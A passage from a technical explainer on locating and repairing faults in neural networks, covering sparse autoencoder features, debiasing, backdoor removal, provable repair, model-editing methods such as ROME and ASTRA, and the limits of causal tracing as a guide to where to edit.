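- loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) ]

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and m is the number of features. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second part penalises active features, so most strengths are zero. A larger λ makes the description sparser but less accurate. Some newer versions drop this penalty and limit the number of active features directly.

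Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, where the hidden state has 2,304 numbers. Training each SAE took about 12 hours on one high-end processor. People or language models can then describe the SAE's features from their top activations, just as they describe neurons.

A low loss does not guarantee that an SAE has found the features the network uses. In the two-neuron layer, suppose decimals and dates often occur together, producing activations of 0.5 and 0.87. An SAE with the true directions needs both features at strength 1, so its penalty is 2λ. An SAE with a single "decimal and date" direction at (0.5, 0.87) reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of λ. If the combination is frequent enough, training will favour the merged feature.

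### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features to repair a classifier. They trained it on activations from the small language model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, the classifier identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

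Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use attribution to find the features that most affect the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person read each feature's top texts, and the words it makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same unbalanced data.

The first step found 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including one that promotes words associated with women. They tried to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. For comparison, they used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and replaced those neurons' activations with averages. This gave the neuron method information about gender that SHIFT did not have.

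| Accuracy on balanced data (%) | Profession | Gender (50 is ideal) | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The four groups are male and female professors and nurses. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data. The human judgements also compared well with choosing 55 features with the help of the balanced data, which gave the same accuracy on professions and a lower score for the worst group.

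Removing equal numbers of neurons and features is not quite a fair comparison, however. If a network spreads information about gender over hundreds of neurons, removing 55 of them will leave much of it intact. In a separate test on grammar, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's performance, while fewer than 100 parts of a feature circuit explained most of it. That comparison is uneven too, because some of those parts were error terms, which hold everything the SAE failed to reconstruct at one point in the network. The practical advantage of features is that a person can examine 67 of them and decide which to remove.

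The task may also have been too easy. Hua (2025), in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training. Without an SAE, the resulting classifier was 86.5% accurate at the layer Marks and colleagues used and 93.7% accurate at an earlier layer. Hua also found that removing just the 10 gender features closest to the input words gave 85.6% accuracy. SHIFT might therefore have worked mainly by deleting words indirectly.

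Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected and that this weakens his confidence in SHIFT on harder tasks. He still thinks the approach is useful when nobody can collect data that separates the wanted signal from the unwanted one. Deleting words works only if the unwanted signal consists of particular words.

### Doubts about the features

The most influential negative result came from an interpretability team at Google DeepMind (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), which tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised with tricks that were absent from the training data. A linear probe, which learns one direction from labelled examples, was almost perfect even on the new tricks. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear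 probe on the new tricks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of this gap. The team reduced its work on SAEs because of this and other failures.

Marks replied that this experiment does not test whether SAEs break activations down correctly, because even with perfect features, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which to keep, as in SHIFT. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs are missing the right concepts.

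Korznikov and colleagues tested the features more directly, using artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. If real SAEs behave the same way, they will tend to miss features behind rare errors.

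On real language models, where nobody knows the true features, one study compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fit the features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. However, the mildest version only required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. This left up to 36% of its squared length free to change, so the version could still learn a good deal. The comparison is better evidence that the standard tests are too easy than that trained features are meaningless. Features also vary between training runs, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% recur when the random starting point changes.

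A common reply is that SAEs failed because they were used for the wrong kind of task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are weak at acting on concepts people have already specified but useful for finding new ones. For repair, this would mean using a probe when there are labelled examples of the suspected cause, and an SAE when there is no suspected cause.

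Smith and colleagues had one such success when their SAE features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with brackets. A probe could exploit this difference, so they corrected the data before the main comparison. The correction probably helped the linear probes. But they think they could have found the problem without SAEs given more time, and Marks acknowledges that linear probes have exposed similar flaws in other datasets.

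## Ways to repair a located part

A search for a fault produces a list of neurons or weights, or a direction. The simplest repair switches off the listed parts. Other repairs give them new values, which a program can find by trial and error, by solving equations or by training. Only some of these methods guarantee anything about the result, and those guarantees cover less than they appear to.

### Switching neurons off or reversing them

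Permanently ablating a neuron, for instance by setting its outgoing weights to zero, can repair a fault. This method suits backdoors better than most other faults because ordinary inputs do not contain the attacker's trigger. Removing a neuron that responds only to the trigger therefore does not change the network's output on ordinary inputs.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues published AI-Lancet, a method for finding and disabling such neurons, in 2021. According to *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024), it works as follows:

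1. Find the region of a misclassified picture that leads to the wrong label.
2. Make a companion picture without that region.
3. Compare the features that the network computes for the two pictures.
4. Rank the neurons by their contribution to the features that differ, and ablate them progressively to find the ones behind the error.
5. Reverse the sign of those neurons' values, or train them on extra samples.

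Reversing a neuron's sign needs no training data and has a stronger effect than switching the neuron off. If a neuron adds 3 to the score of the attacker's label, switching it off lowers the score by 3, and reversing it lowers the score by 6. The larger reduction can compensate for backdoor neurons that the search missed. But if the same neuron adds 0.5 to the score of the correct label on ordinary inputs, reversing it lowers that label's score by 1 instead of 0.5.

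A related method, IDNN, looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values can be frozen to remove the unwanted behaviour. It has worked against backdoors, unfairness and poor recognition of particular classes, and it does not need to search for new weights.

All these repairs depend heavily on finding the right neurons. *BDefects4NN* (2024) tests the repairs on networks with planted backdoors whose infected neurons are known. Pruning, which removes the suspected neurons, lowered the attack's success rate by only 39.54% on average. This is probably partly because the suspected neurons were often the wrong ones, since the six localisation methods scored just 17.64% on average for finding the infected neurons.

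### Searching for better values

Arachne and CARE keep the located neurons and look for better weights. Both use particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate repair is a list of new values for the located weights. In every round, a candidate moves partly towards the best position it has found itself and partly towards the best position that any candidate has found:

- velocity ← c × (velocity + r₁ × (own best − position) + r₂ × (overall best − position))
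- position ← position + velocity

Here r₁ and r₂ are random numbers and c is a constant that keeps the steps from growing. This is Arachne's version, and CARE's differs only in its constants. Both stop after 100 rounds, or after ten rounds without improvement. The search needs no gradient, so it can directly optimise the number of inputs the network gets right.

A fitness function scores the candidates. In the 2019 version of Arachne, Sohn and colleagues use:

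fitness = (failures fixed + 1) / (loss on failing inputs + 1) + (successes kept + 1) / (loss on passing inputs + 1)

The loss terms raise a candidate's score for progress that has not yet changed an answer. Because the formula uses counts instead of shares, it strongly favours cautious repairs. Suppose there are 5 failing and 200 passing inputs. A candidate that fixes nothing and breaks nothing, with losses of 2 on the failing inputs and 0.1 on the passing ones, scores 1/3 + 201/1.1 = 183. A candidate that fixes all five but breaks ten others, with losses of 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, scores 6/1.1 + 191/1.2 = 165.

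Arachne's repairs to the CIFAR-10 classifier were also conservative. It corrected 44% of the chosen errors in which birds were labelled as deer, while retraining on the same inputs corrected 75%. But in 80% of runs, Arachne fixed at least one error without causing errors on any of the 200 passing inputs, compared with 20% for retraining. In another experiment, it reduced the number of cats labelled as dogs by 21.3% on test images. The main side effect was that more dogs were labelled as cats.

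CARE uses a score that should be as low as possible:

score = (1 − α) × misbehaviour + α × (1 − accuracy)

The user chooses α, which sets the importance of accuracy. For the income network from the first section, Sun and colleagues set α to 0.8 and searched for new weights for the 13 selected neurons. The gap between women and men fell from 1.30 to 0.70 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

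CARE reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from over 98% to under 1%, with little or no loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues assumed that the defender does not know the trigger, so they first reconstructed an approximate one from the network. They also measured the attack's success with this reconstructed trigger, so it is somewhat uncertain how well the repair works against the attacker's real one.

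Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *REPTRAN*, apply this kind of search to a Vision Transformer, an image classifier with the same kind of layers as a language model. Their method, RepTran, changes weights in the last MLP block only. Its search creates new candidates by combining existing ones, and maximises:

fitness = average score on passing inputs + α × average score on failing inputs

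An input scores 1 if the network gets it right, and 1 / (1 + loss) otherwise. Averages give a handful of failing inputs as much influence as thousands of passing ones, even before α, which was usually 10, increases it further. The researchers tested 18 sets of errors, such as images of one class that the network assigns to another, and measured the results on new images:

| Method | Weights changed | Targeted errors corrected | Correct answers broken |
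|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | about 11 | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random choice | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |

RepTran outperforms Arachne mostly because it changes more weights. When Ishimoto and colleagues used Arachne's scores to select the same number of weights, the two methods' repair rates differed by a statistically significant amount in only one of eight comparisons.

The break rate of 1.5% also means many new errors, because the network starts with so many correct answers. For the most common confusion between two classes in CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, RepTran corrected 20 of the 21 errors in the test set. It also broke 0.9% of about 9,100 correct answers, or roughly 80 images. It may have corrected other errors too, which these rates do not include. Still, such a repair makes sense only if the targeted error is much more serious than the new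 ones.

### Solving for a change that must work

A solver can treat the changes to the weights as unknowns and the desired answers as conditions. NNrepair does this for one layer at a time. In an example from Usman and colleagues, a network gives an input scores of 5.91 for class 0 and 5.62 for class 1, but class 1 is correct. The located weight carries an activation of 3.3 to the score for class 1. If δ is the change in the weight, the repair requires:

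5.62 + 3.3δ > 5.91, so δ > 0.09

Another input, which the network handles correctly, scores 3 for class 0 and 2.25 for class 1, and the same weight carries an activation of 1.5. Keeping its label requires:

2.25 + 1.5δ < 3, so δ < 0.5

Usman and colleagues raise the weight by 0.1, from 1.5 to 1.6, which satisfies both conditions.

Solving for all classes together is too slow, so NNrepair makes a separate repaired network for each class and then combines them. It improved accuracy by up to 45.56 points on poisoned data and 10.40 points on adversarial inputs, but only by 0.20 points on ordinary data. In a comparison by Sun and colleagues, NNrepair reduced the success of backdoor attacks by 19.3%, while CARE reduced it by 99.9%. They suggest that NNrepair is at a disadvantage when a fault extends over several layers.

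The equations become much harder to solve if the changed weights feed into neurons that can switch on or off. In the faulty two-neuron network from the first section, the output is A − B, and the input (1, 1) gives 1 instead of 0. Raising B's weight on x₁ from 1 to 2 makes B equal 2 on this input, which corrects the output to 0. But the same change switches B on for the input (1, 0), raising it from 0 to 2 − 1 = 1, so the output there changes from the correct value of 1 to 0.

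Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by keeping two copies of the network. The copy with the original weights determines only which neurons are on, while the copy with the changed weights computes the values. With the same change as before, B stays off for (1, 0) because it is off in the original copy, and all four outputs are correct.

In this arrangement, the output depends linearly on changes to any one layer:

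new output = old output + J × Δ

Here Δ is the list of changes and J is the gradient of the output with respect to that layer's weights. The formula is exact for this network, though it would be an approximation for an ordinary one. A linear program can therefore find the smallest change to that layer that corrects every listed input, or prove that no such change exists. This method is called PRDNN.

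PRDNN can repair a network for infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a digit classifier whose accuracy drops from 96.5% to 20% on foggy pictures. The pictures with intermediate amounts of fog lie on a line between the clear picture and the foggy one, and the network's output along that line consists of straight pieces. If the output meets the requirement at both ends of a piece, it also meets it everywhere in between. The method is practical for lines and flat surfaces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case.

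Using two copies can make the output jump when the input changes only slightly. In the example, moving the input from (1, 0) to (1, 0.01) turns B on with a value of 2 + 0.01 − 1 = 1.01. A is also 1.01, so the output drops from 1 to 0. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, criticise PRDNN for such jumps and for changing outputs far from the failing input.

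REASSURE leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds a small patch network. The patch acts on one linear region, which is the set of inputs that activate the same neurons as the failing input. A linear program finds the smallest correction that works throughout the region. A second part of the patch confines the correction to the region by outputting 1 inside it and falling quickly to 0 outside.

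In an example from Fu and Li, the output should lie between 0 and 2, but the input (0.9, 0.9) gives 2.6. In that region, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. Adding 0.25 − 1.25x₁ lowers the output to 1.725 and keeps the whole region within range. (The correction printed in the paper, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, fixes this input but lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3.)

REASSURE can always construct a patch for a failing input, and inputs farther away keep their old outputs. But a large network can have a huge number of regions, and because the patch's effect is strictly local, a patch for one photograph may do nothing for a similar photograph in the next region.

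Solving also takes time. Ishimoto and colleagues tested PRoViT, a provable method for Vision Transformers, on the same block as RepTran. With 200 classes, the version that relies entirely on a linear program did not finish within 30 minutes in five of nine tests.

### Writing a new answer into a language model

An MLP block outputs Wk, where k is the vector of its neurons' activations and each column of the matrix W is one neuron's write vector. Some researchers treat the block as a memory that stores the value Wk under the key k. ROME, a method for changing a single fact, overwrites the value for one key.

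Let q be the key for the subject of the fact, and v the output that would make the model give the new answer. ROME finds v by gradient optimisation. The change Δ to the matrix then has to satisfy:

(W + Δ)q = v, or Δq = r, where r = v − Wq

Many matrices satisfy this, and ROME takes the one that disturbs ordinary text least. If C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of text, the average squared change in the block's output is tr(ΔCΔᵀ). Minimising this under the condition Δq = r, with a list of Lagrange multipliers μ, gives 2ΔC = μqᵀ. Δ is therefore a multiple of qᵀC⁻¹ in every row, and the condition determines the multiples:

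Δ = r (C⁻¹q)ᵀ / (qᵀC⁻¹q)

A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one list has rank one, which is why people call this a rank-one update.

AlphaEdit adds a stricter condition, which is that a set of protected keys must keep their values exactly. Let P be the matrix that removes from a key everything that lies along the protected keys, so that Pk = 0 for each of them. For a single edit, the smallest change that meets both conditions is:

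Δ = r (Pq)ᵀ / (qᵀPq)

Multiplying this by a protected key gives zero. The update lies in what mathematicians call the null space of the protected keys.

Take a block with two neurons, a single output and the weights (2, 1). The key (1, 1) gives 3 and should give 5. The key (1, 0) is common in ordinary text and should go on giving 2. Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

| Edit | Change to the weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
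|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Smallest change | (1, 1) | 5 | 3 |
| ROME | (0.4, 1.6) | 5 | 2.4 |
| AlphaEdit, protecting (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 5 | 2 |

If the key to be edited were (2, 0), it would lie entirely along the protected key, so Pq would be zero and AlphaEdit would have no solution. In real models, keys from a large sample of text point in nearly every direction. AlphaEdit therefore has to treat directions with little activity as free, so its protection is only approximate.

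Another problem is that a key may identify the subject of a prompt but not the relation being queried. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that the effect of such edits often depends on the subject but not on the relation. An edit to a person's birthplace could therefore affect an answer about where the person works.

Code is harder to correct than a short fact, because an outdated function call can lead to wrong tokens in many places. Neuron Patching and its successor STAR change the write vectors of selected neurons. In simplified form, each vector w moves towards the token the model should produce and away from the one it does produce:

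w ← w + step size × (direction of the wanted token − direction of the produced token)

Gu and colleagues found that corrections for different tokens interfere with each other. Suppose two tokens each need their lead raised by 2, and each unit of correction to one lowers the other's lead by 0.5. After the first is corrected by 2, the second needs a correction of 3, which lowers the first's lead by 1.5. Solving for both corrections together gives 4 for each token, since 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.

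Their method, ASTRA (unrelated to the language model GPT-6 Astra), solves for all failing tokens together:

change to a neuron's write vector = D × sum over failing tokens of (strength × activation × direction)

The strengths come from solving a small system of linear equations. D is small for neurons that are active on unrelated prompts. This is a simpler version of AlphaEdit's protection. Because the change affects later layers, ASTRA checks the model again after each solution and repeats the calculation up to ten times. When the tokens were instead corrected one by one, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 34 percentage points.

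Gu and colleagues compared these methods on tasks that require a changed Python or Rust library function. Each model received one worked solution per repair. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA):

| Method | Programs that pass | Seconds per repair | Effect on unrelated code, 1B model | Effect on unrelated code, 8B and 9B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20.1% | – | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 38.7% | 5.4 | −10.8% | −1.4%, −4.8% |
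| STAR | 48.4% | 5.8 | −1.7% | +0.2%, −1.6% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 35.8% | 1.3 | −0.2% | +0.1%, −2.4% |
| ASTRA | 66.7% | 2.7 | −4.1% | −0.1%, −2.0% |

The last two columns give the relative change in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference text. AlphaEdit had the largest side effects despite its protection against them, possibly because the protected keys came from encyclopedia articles and the test used code. ASTRA took its unrelated prompts from programming tasks.

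Every repair in this comparison started from the original weights, so the results do not show what happens when hundreds of repairs accumulate in one model. Gu and colleagues cite studies in which many successive edits damaged general abilities.

### Training only the located weights

Ordinary training can also make the repair if it leaves every other weight frozen. A mask m, which is 1 for located weights and 0 for the rest, is enough:

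w ← w − learning rate × m × gradient

*Neural Network Surgery* (2021) argues that the side effects of a repair depend on how many weights it changes. Its best method changed one weight in 100,000 and caused fewer side effects than ordinary tuning. RESCUE also ends with a step of this kind.

The choice of training examples matters as much as the mask. *BAN* (2024) points out that training on clean data does little to remove a backdoor, because clean inputs do not activate it. The gradient for a neuron's outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activation, so an inactive neuron's outgoing weights do not change. BAN therefore adds noise to the weights, chosen to cause as many errors as possible, and trains the network to answer correctly despite the noise. The noise pushes backdoor neurons towards the attacker's label, so it takes the place of the unknown trigger.

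When suitable examples are available, few methods do better than training. Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran's search with a version of PRoViT that trains the chosen block until the model gets every repair example right. This version corrected on average 10% more of the targeted errors in new images and took 84% less time, but broke 20% more correct answers. The researchers attribute both its speed and the additional broken answers to overfitting, although its repairs did carry over to new images. Another version combined one round of training with a linear program. It corrected 5% more errors than RepTran and broke 20% fewer correct answers, but took 51% longer.

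### Removing a direction

If a fault writes an unwanted direction into the hidden state, a repair can remove that direction from the weights:

W ← W − αuuᵀW

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1. The product uᵀW gives the size of each column's component along u, and multiplying by u gives the columns to subtract. Setting α = 1 removes this component entirely, and a value above 1 reverses it. GPT-6 Astra reversed it when editing the looping model described in the first section.

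An example from Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, shows why this differs from undoing the damage. Suppose an original column is (1, 2) and a fault adds (3, 0), so the damaged column is (4, 2). Subtracting (3, 0) restores (1, 2). Removing the horizontal direction leaves (0, 2), because it also deletes the 1 that belonged there. The network may behave normally again even though the column is still wrong. Bolla and colleagues measure what remains:

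remaining weight error = distance from repaired to original / distance from damaged to original

In this example it is 1/3. Setting α to 0.75 would restore the column exactly, since 4 − 0.75 × 4 = 1, but choosing that value requires knowing the original.

Bolla and colleagues damaged small language models by adding a direction to 64 columns in each of two layers. The direction favoured hesitation words over the right answers to a task that involves pairs of adjectives such as "hot" and "cold". They estimated it in two ways. One compares what a layer writes at the answer position with what it writes on average over the preceding words, using eight prompts. The other looks for a shared direction among the largest columns and needs no prompts. The table gives accuracy on the task for the three models that generate text:

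| Accuracy (%) | SmolLM2-135M | Pythia-70M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0 | 70.3 | 76.6 |
| Damaged | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction estimated from prompts, removed | 74.5 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| Direction estimated from weights, removed | 74.5 | 0 | 76.6 |
| Low-rank training | 87.0 | 0 | 89.6 |
| Low-rank training on located columns | 82.8 | 39.1 | 92.2 |
| Removal (using prompts), then low-rank training | 92.7 | 55.7 | 100 |

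The better estimate brought each model close to its original accuracy, but neither estimate worked on all three models. In Pythia, the estimate from the weights failed even though it selected the right two layers. The more successful edits left a weight error of about 0.07, much smaller than the error in the two-dimensional example.

Training could raise accuracy above its original level because it also taught the models the task. On Pythia, training helped only when it was limited to the located columns or followed a removal, and the results after removal varied widely between runs. The test favours removing a direction because Bolla and colleagues created the damage by adding one. A fault learned in training may not have such a simple form.

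### Data, guarantees and scale

| Repair | Data needed once the part is located | Guarantee | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off or reversing neurons | None | None | 8 billion weights (RESCUE's switches) |
| Search (Arachne, CARE, RepTran) | Passing and failing inputs, or a measure of misbehaviour | None | Vision Transformer, about 86 million weights |
| Constraint solving (NNrepair) | Passing and failing inputs | Each class's network meets its conditions, but the combined network may not | Digit and photograph classifiers |
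| Provable repair (PRDNN, REASSURE, PRoViT) | Failing inputs and the required outputs | Every listed input becomes correct if a solution exists | About 86 million weights or more (PRoViT, on a Vision Transformer) |
| Closed-form edits (AlphaEdit, STAR, ASTRA) | A correct answer and, for AlphaEdit and ASTRA, unrelated text | AlphaEdit: the edited key gets its new value. The final answer carries no guarantee | 9 billion weights |
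| Training located weights | Examples with correct answers | None | 8 billion weights (RESCUE) |
| Removing a direction | None, or a few prompts to estimate it | At α = 1, the chosen columns have nothing left along the direction | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 500 million weights |

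## Whether locating a fault shows where to repair it

Most of the repairs in the previous section change the part that a search has located. This makes sense if three things are true:

1. The error has a local cause, such as a few neurons or one layer.
2. The search finds that cause.
3. The place that causes the error is also the best place to repair it.

A repair can succeed even when one of these three assumptions is false, because a change in one place can compensate for an error that starts in another. GPT-6 Astra's edit to the looping model may have worked this way. Researchers have therefore tested the assumptions separately, mostly on facts that language models recall.

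### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

Causal tracing looks for the layers in which a language model retrieves a fact. It is a form of denoising, the kind of patching that copies activations from a good run into a bad one. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

1. Run the model, save its activations and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" collapses.
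3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved output of a few neighbouring MLP blocks at one token.
4. Calculate the share of the lost probability that returns, which is the tracing effect.

In this example, the noise lowers the probability from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some blocks raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 50%.

The developers of ROME used average tracing results to decide which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing also gives the best layer for each individual fact. They traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Then they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, at nine different layers in turn, and scored every edit:

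rewrite score = (new answer's probability after − before) / (1 − before)

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should score higher in layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

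These figures partly reflect a ceiling, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most with fine-tuning on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite the noise.

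They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since every layer adds to the same hidden state, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing still helped with a broader choice by pointing to the MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better than at other tokens.

### What a successful edit proves

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked the reverse question of whether making a model more truthful by editing a few attention heads shows that truthfulness depends on those heads in particular.

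One experiment started with an existing method, inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in the model Alpaca-7B and selects the 16 whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. It then adds a direction to each selected head's output that points from false answers towards true ones. On questions that people often get wrong, adding the direction worked much better on the selected heads than on 16 random ones.

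This result may be weaker evidence for the location than it seems, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to design the edit, so it may design poor edits for the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, editing the selected heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but editing the same random heads that had looked useless often worked just as well. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective as training the whole set, and none of the five had stood out in the probe.

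The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special role. But a successful edit cannot show what that role is if the same edit works in many other places. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a trained model), describes a study with a similar result. Changing randomly selected regions removed knowledge as effectively as changing located ones.

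Knowledge neurons raise a different problem, because editing them can change a word's probability without changing the model's choice. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same gradient search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several", so the neuron has a real and fairly specific effect. But editing such neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For facts, the success rates that Niu and colleagues cite range from 1.66% to 47.86%, depending on the model and the dataset.

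ROME changes the requested answer far more reliably, but the change is narrow. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer", GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". After another edit changed the model's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store patterns of word use instead of knowledge.

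Hase and colleagues suggest that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues disagree with that conclusion. They think the understanding behind these edits is too limited, because it leaves out the attention heads and the other parts of the circuit.

### How later layers hide a cause

Ablation can also miss a part that contributes to an error, because later parts of a language model often compensate for the loss, as the backup name-copying heads in GPT-2 small do. Researchers call this self-repair, although it restores the model's original output whether that output was right or wrong.

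To measure how much later layers compensate for an ablated part, researchers compare its direct effect, which is what the part itself adds to an answer's score, with its total effect. The total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the part and let all later layers recompute. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured both in a model with seven billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from another attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer and now lowered it less.

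Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 2, and one attention layer adds 3 to that lead. Ablating the layer should reduce the lead to −1, which would correct the answer. But if later layers restore 70% of the 3, the lead falls by only 0.9, to 1.1, and the answer stays wrong. A researcher relying on this test would wrongly rule out the layer as a source of the error. To correct the answer, the researcher would also have to ablate the parts of the later layers that compensate for the loss.

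Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The effect varied greatly between tokens. Later parts of the model sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes more than the ablation had removed.

Perhaps 30% of the compensation comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Before a model calculates its scores, it divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Suppose the contributions to an answer add up to 10 and the size is 5, which gives a score of 2. Removing a head that contributes 2 leaves 8, so the score would fall to 8 / 5 = 1.6 if the size stayed at 5. But the hidden state is now smaller. If its size is 4.5, the score is 8 / 4.5 = 1.78. The score falls by 0.22 instead of 0.4, so rescaling offsets almost half of the expected loss. Researchers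 can prevent this by holding the size at its original value during the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because the most important parts have such large effects that they stand out anyway. Self-repair is a more serious problem for fixing a fault, where the error has to disappear, not just weaken.

Later layers may also counteract an edit. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, even with nothing ablated, each layer in five of seven model families tended to write a vector that partly reversed what the previous layer had written, especially in the first two thirds of the model. When the researchers scaled one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. If the next layer responds to a repair in the same way, it will cancel part of the repair.

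### Comparing with random neurons

To show that a location matters, a study has to repair other neurons too and compare the results. The alternatives can be random neurons or neurons near the bottom of the same ranking. Several details determine whether the comparison is fair:

- **Number of weights.** Changing more weights usually makes a repair easier, so both repairs should change equally many.
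- **Layer and type.** If all the located neurons are in late MLP blocks, the random ones should be too. Otherwise the benefit may come from the layer and not from the particular neurons.
- **Quality of the repair.** The random neurons need an edit that is as well optimised as the one for the located neurons. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, this alone removed most of the difference.
- **Repetition.** A single random set may be unusually good or bad, so the study should try several.
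- **Tests.** Both repairs should face the same new inputs, rewordings and checks for side effects.

Low-ranked neurons can be a weak baseline for judging repairs to high-ranked ones. If a neuron is inactive on the failing inputs, changing its outgoing weights does not change the network's output on those inputs. Outperforming such neurons shows only that a repair needs active neurons, so random active neurons in the same layers are a stricter baseline.

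Few of the studies described so far meet all these conditions. Liu and colleagues, for instance, compared the rows RESCUE selected with random rows when switching rows off, but not when training them. If changing random neurons repairs the error equally well, the located neurons may still cause the error, but locating them did not help with the repair.

### When better localisation gave better repair

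Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing fails as a guide to editing because it ranks parts of the model by their effect on the output. This favours the parts that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Editing those parts can suppress the answer to one kind of question while the model still retrieves the fact and uses it for others.

They looked instead for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact. For a set of athletes, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the hidden state and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then changed the facts by training only those layers, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. For comparison, they trained parts chosen by causal tracing, parts chosen by attribution patching, random parts and random MLP blocks. The located and random parts had the same number of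 trainable weights.

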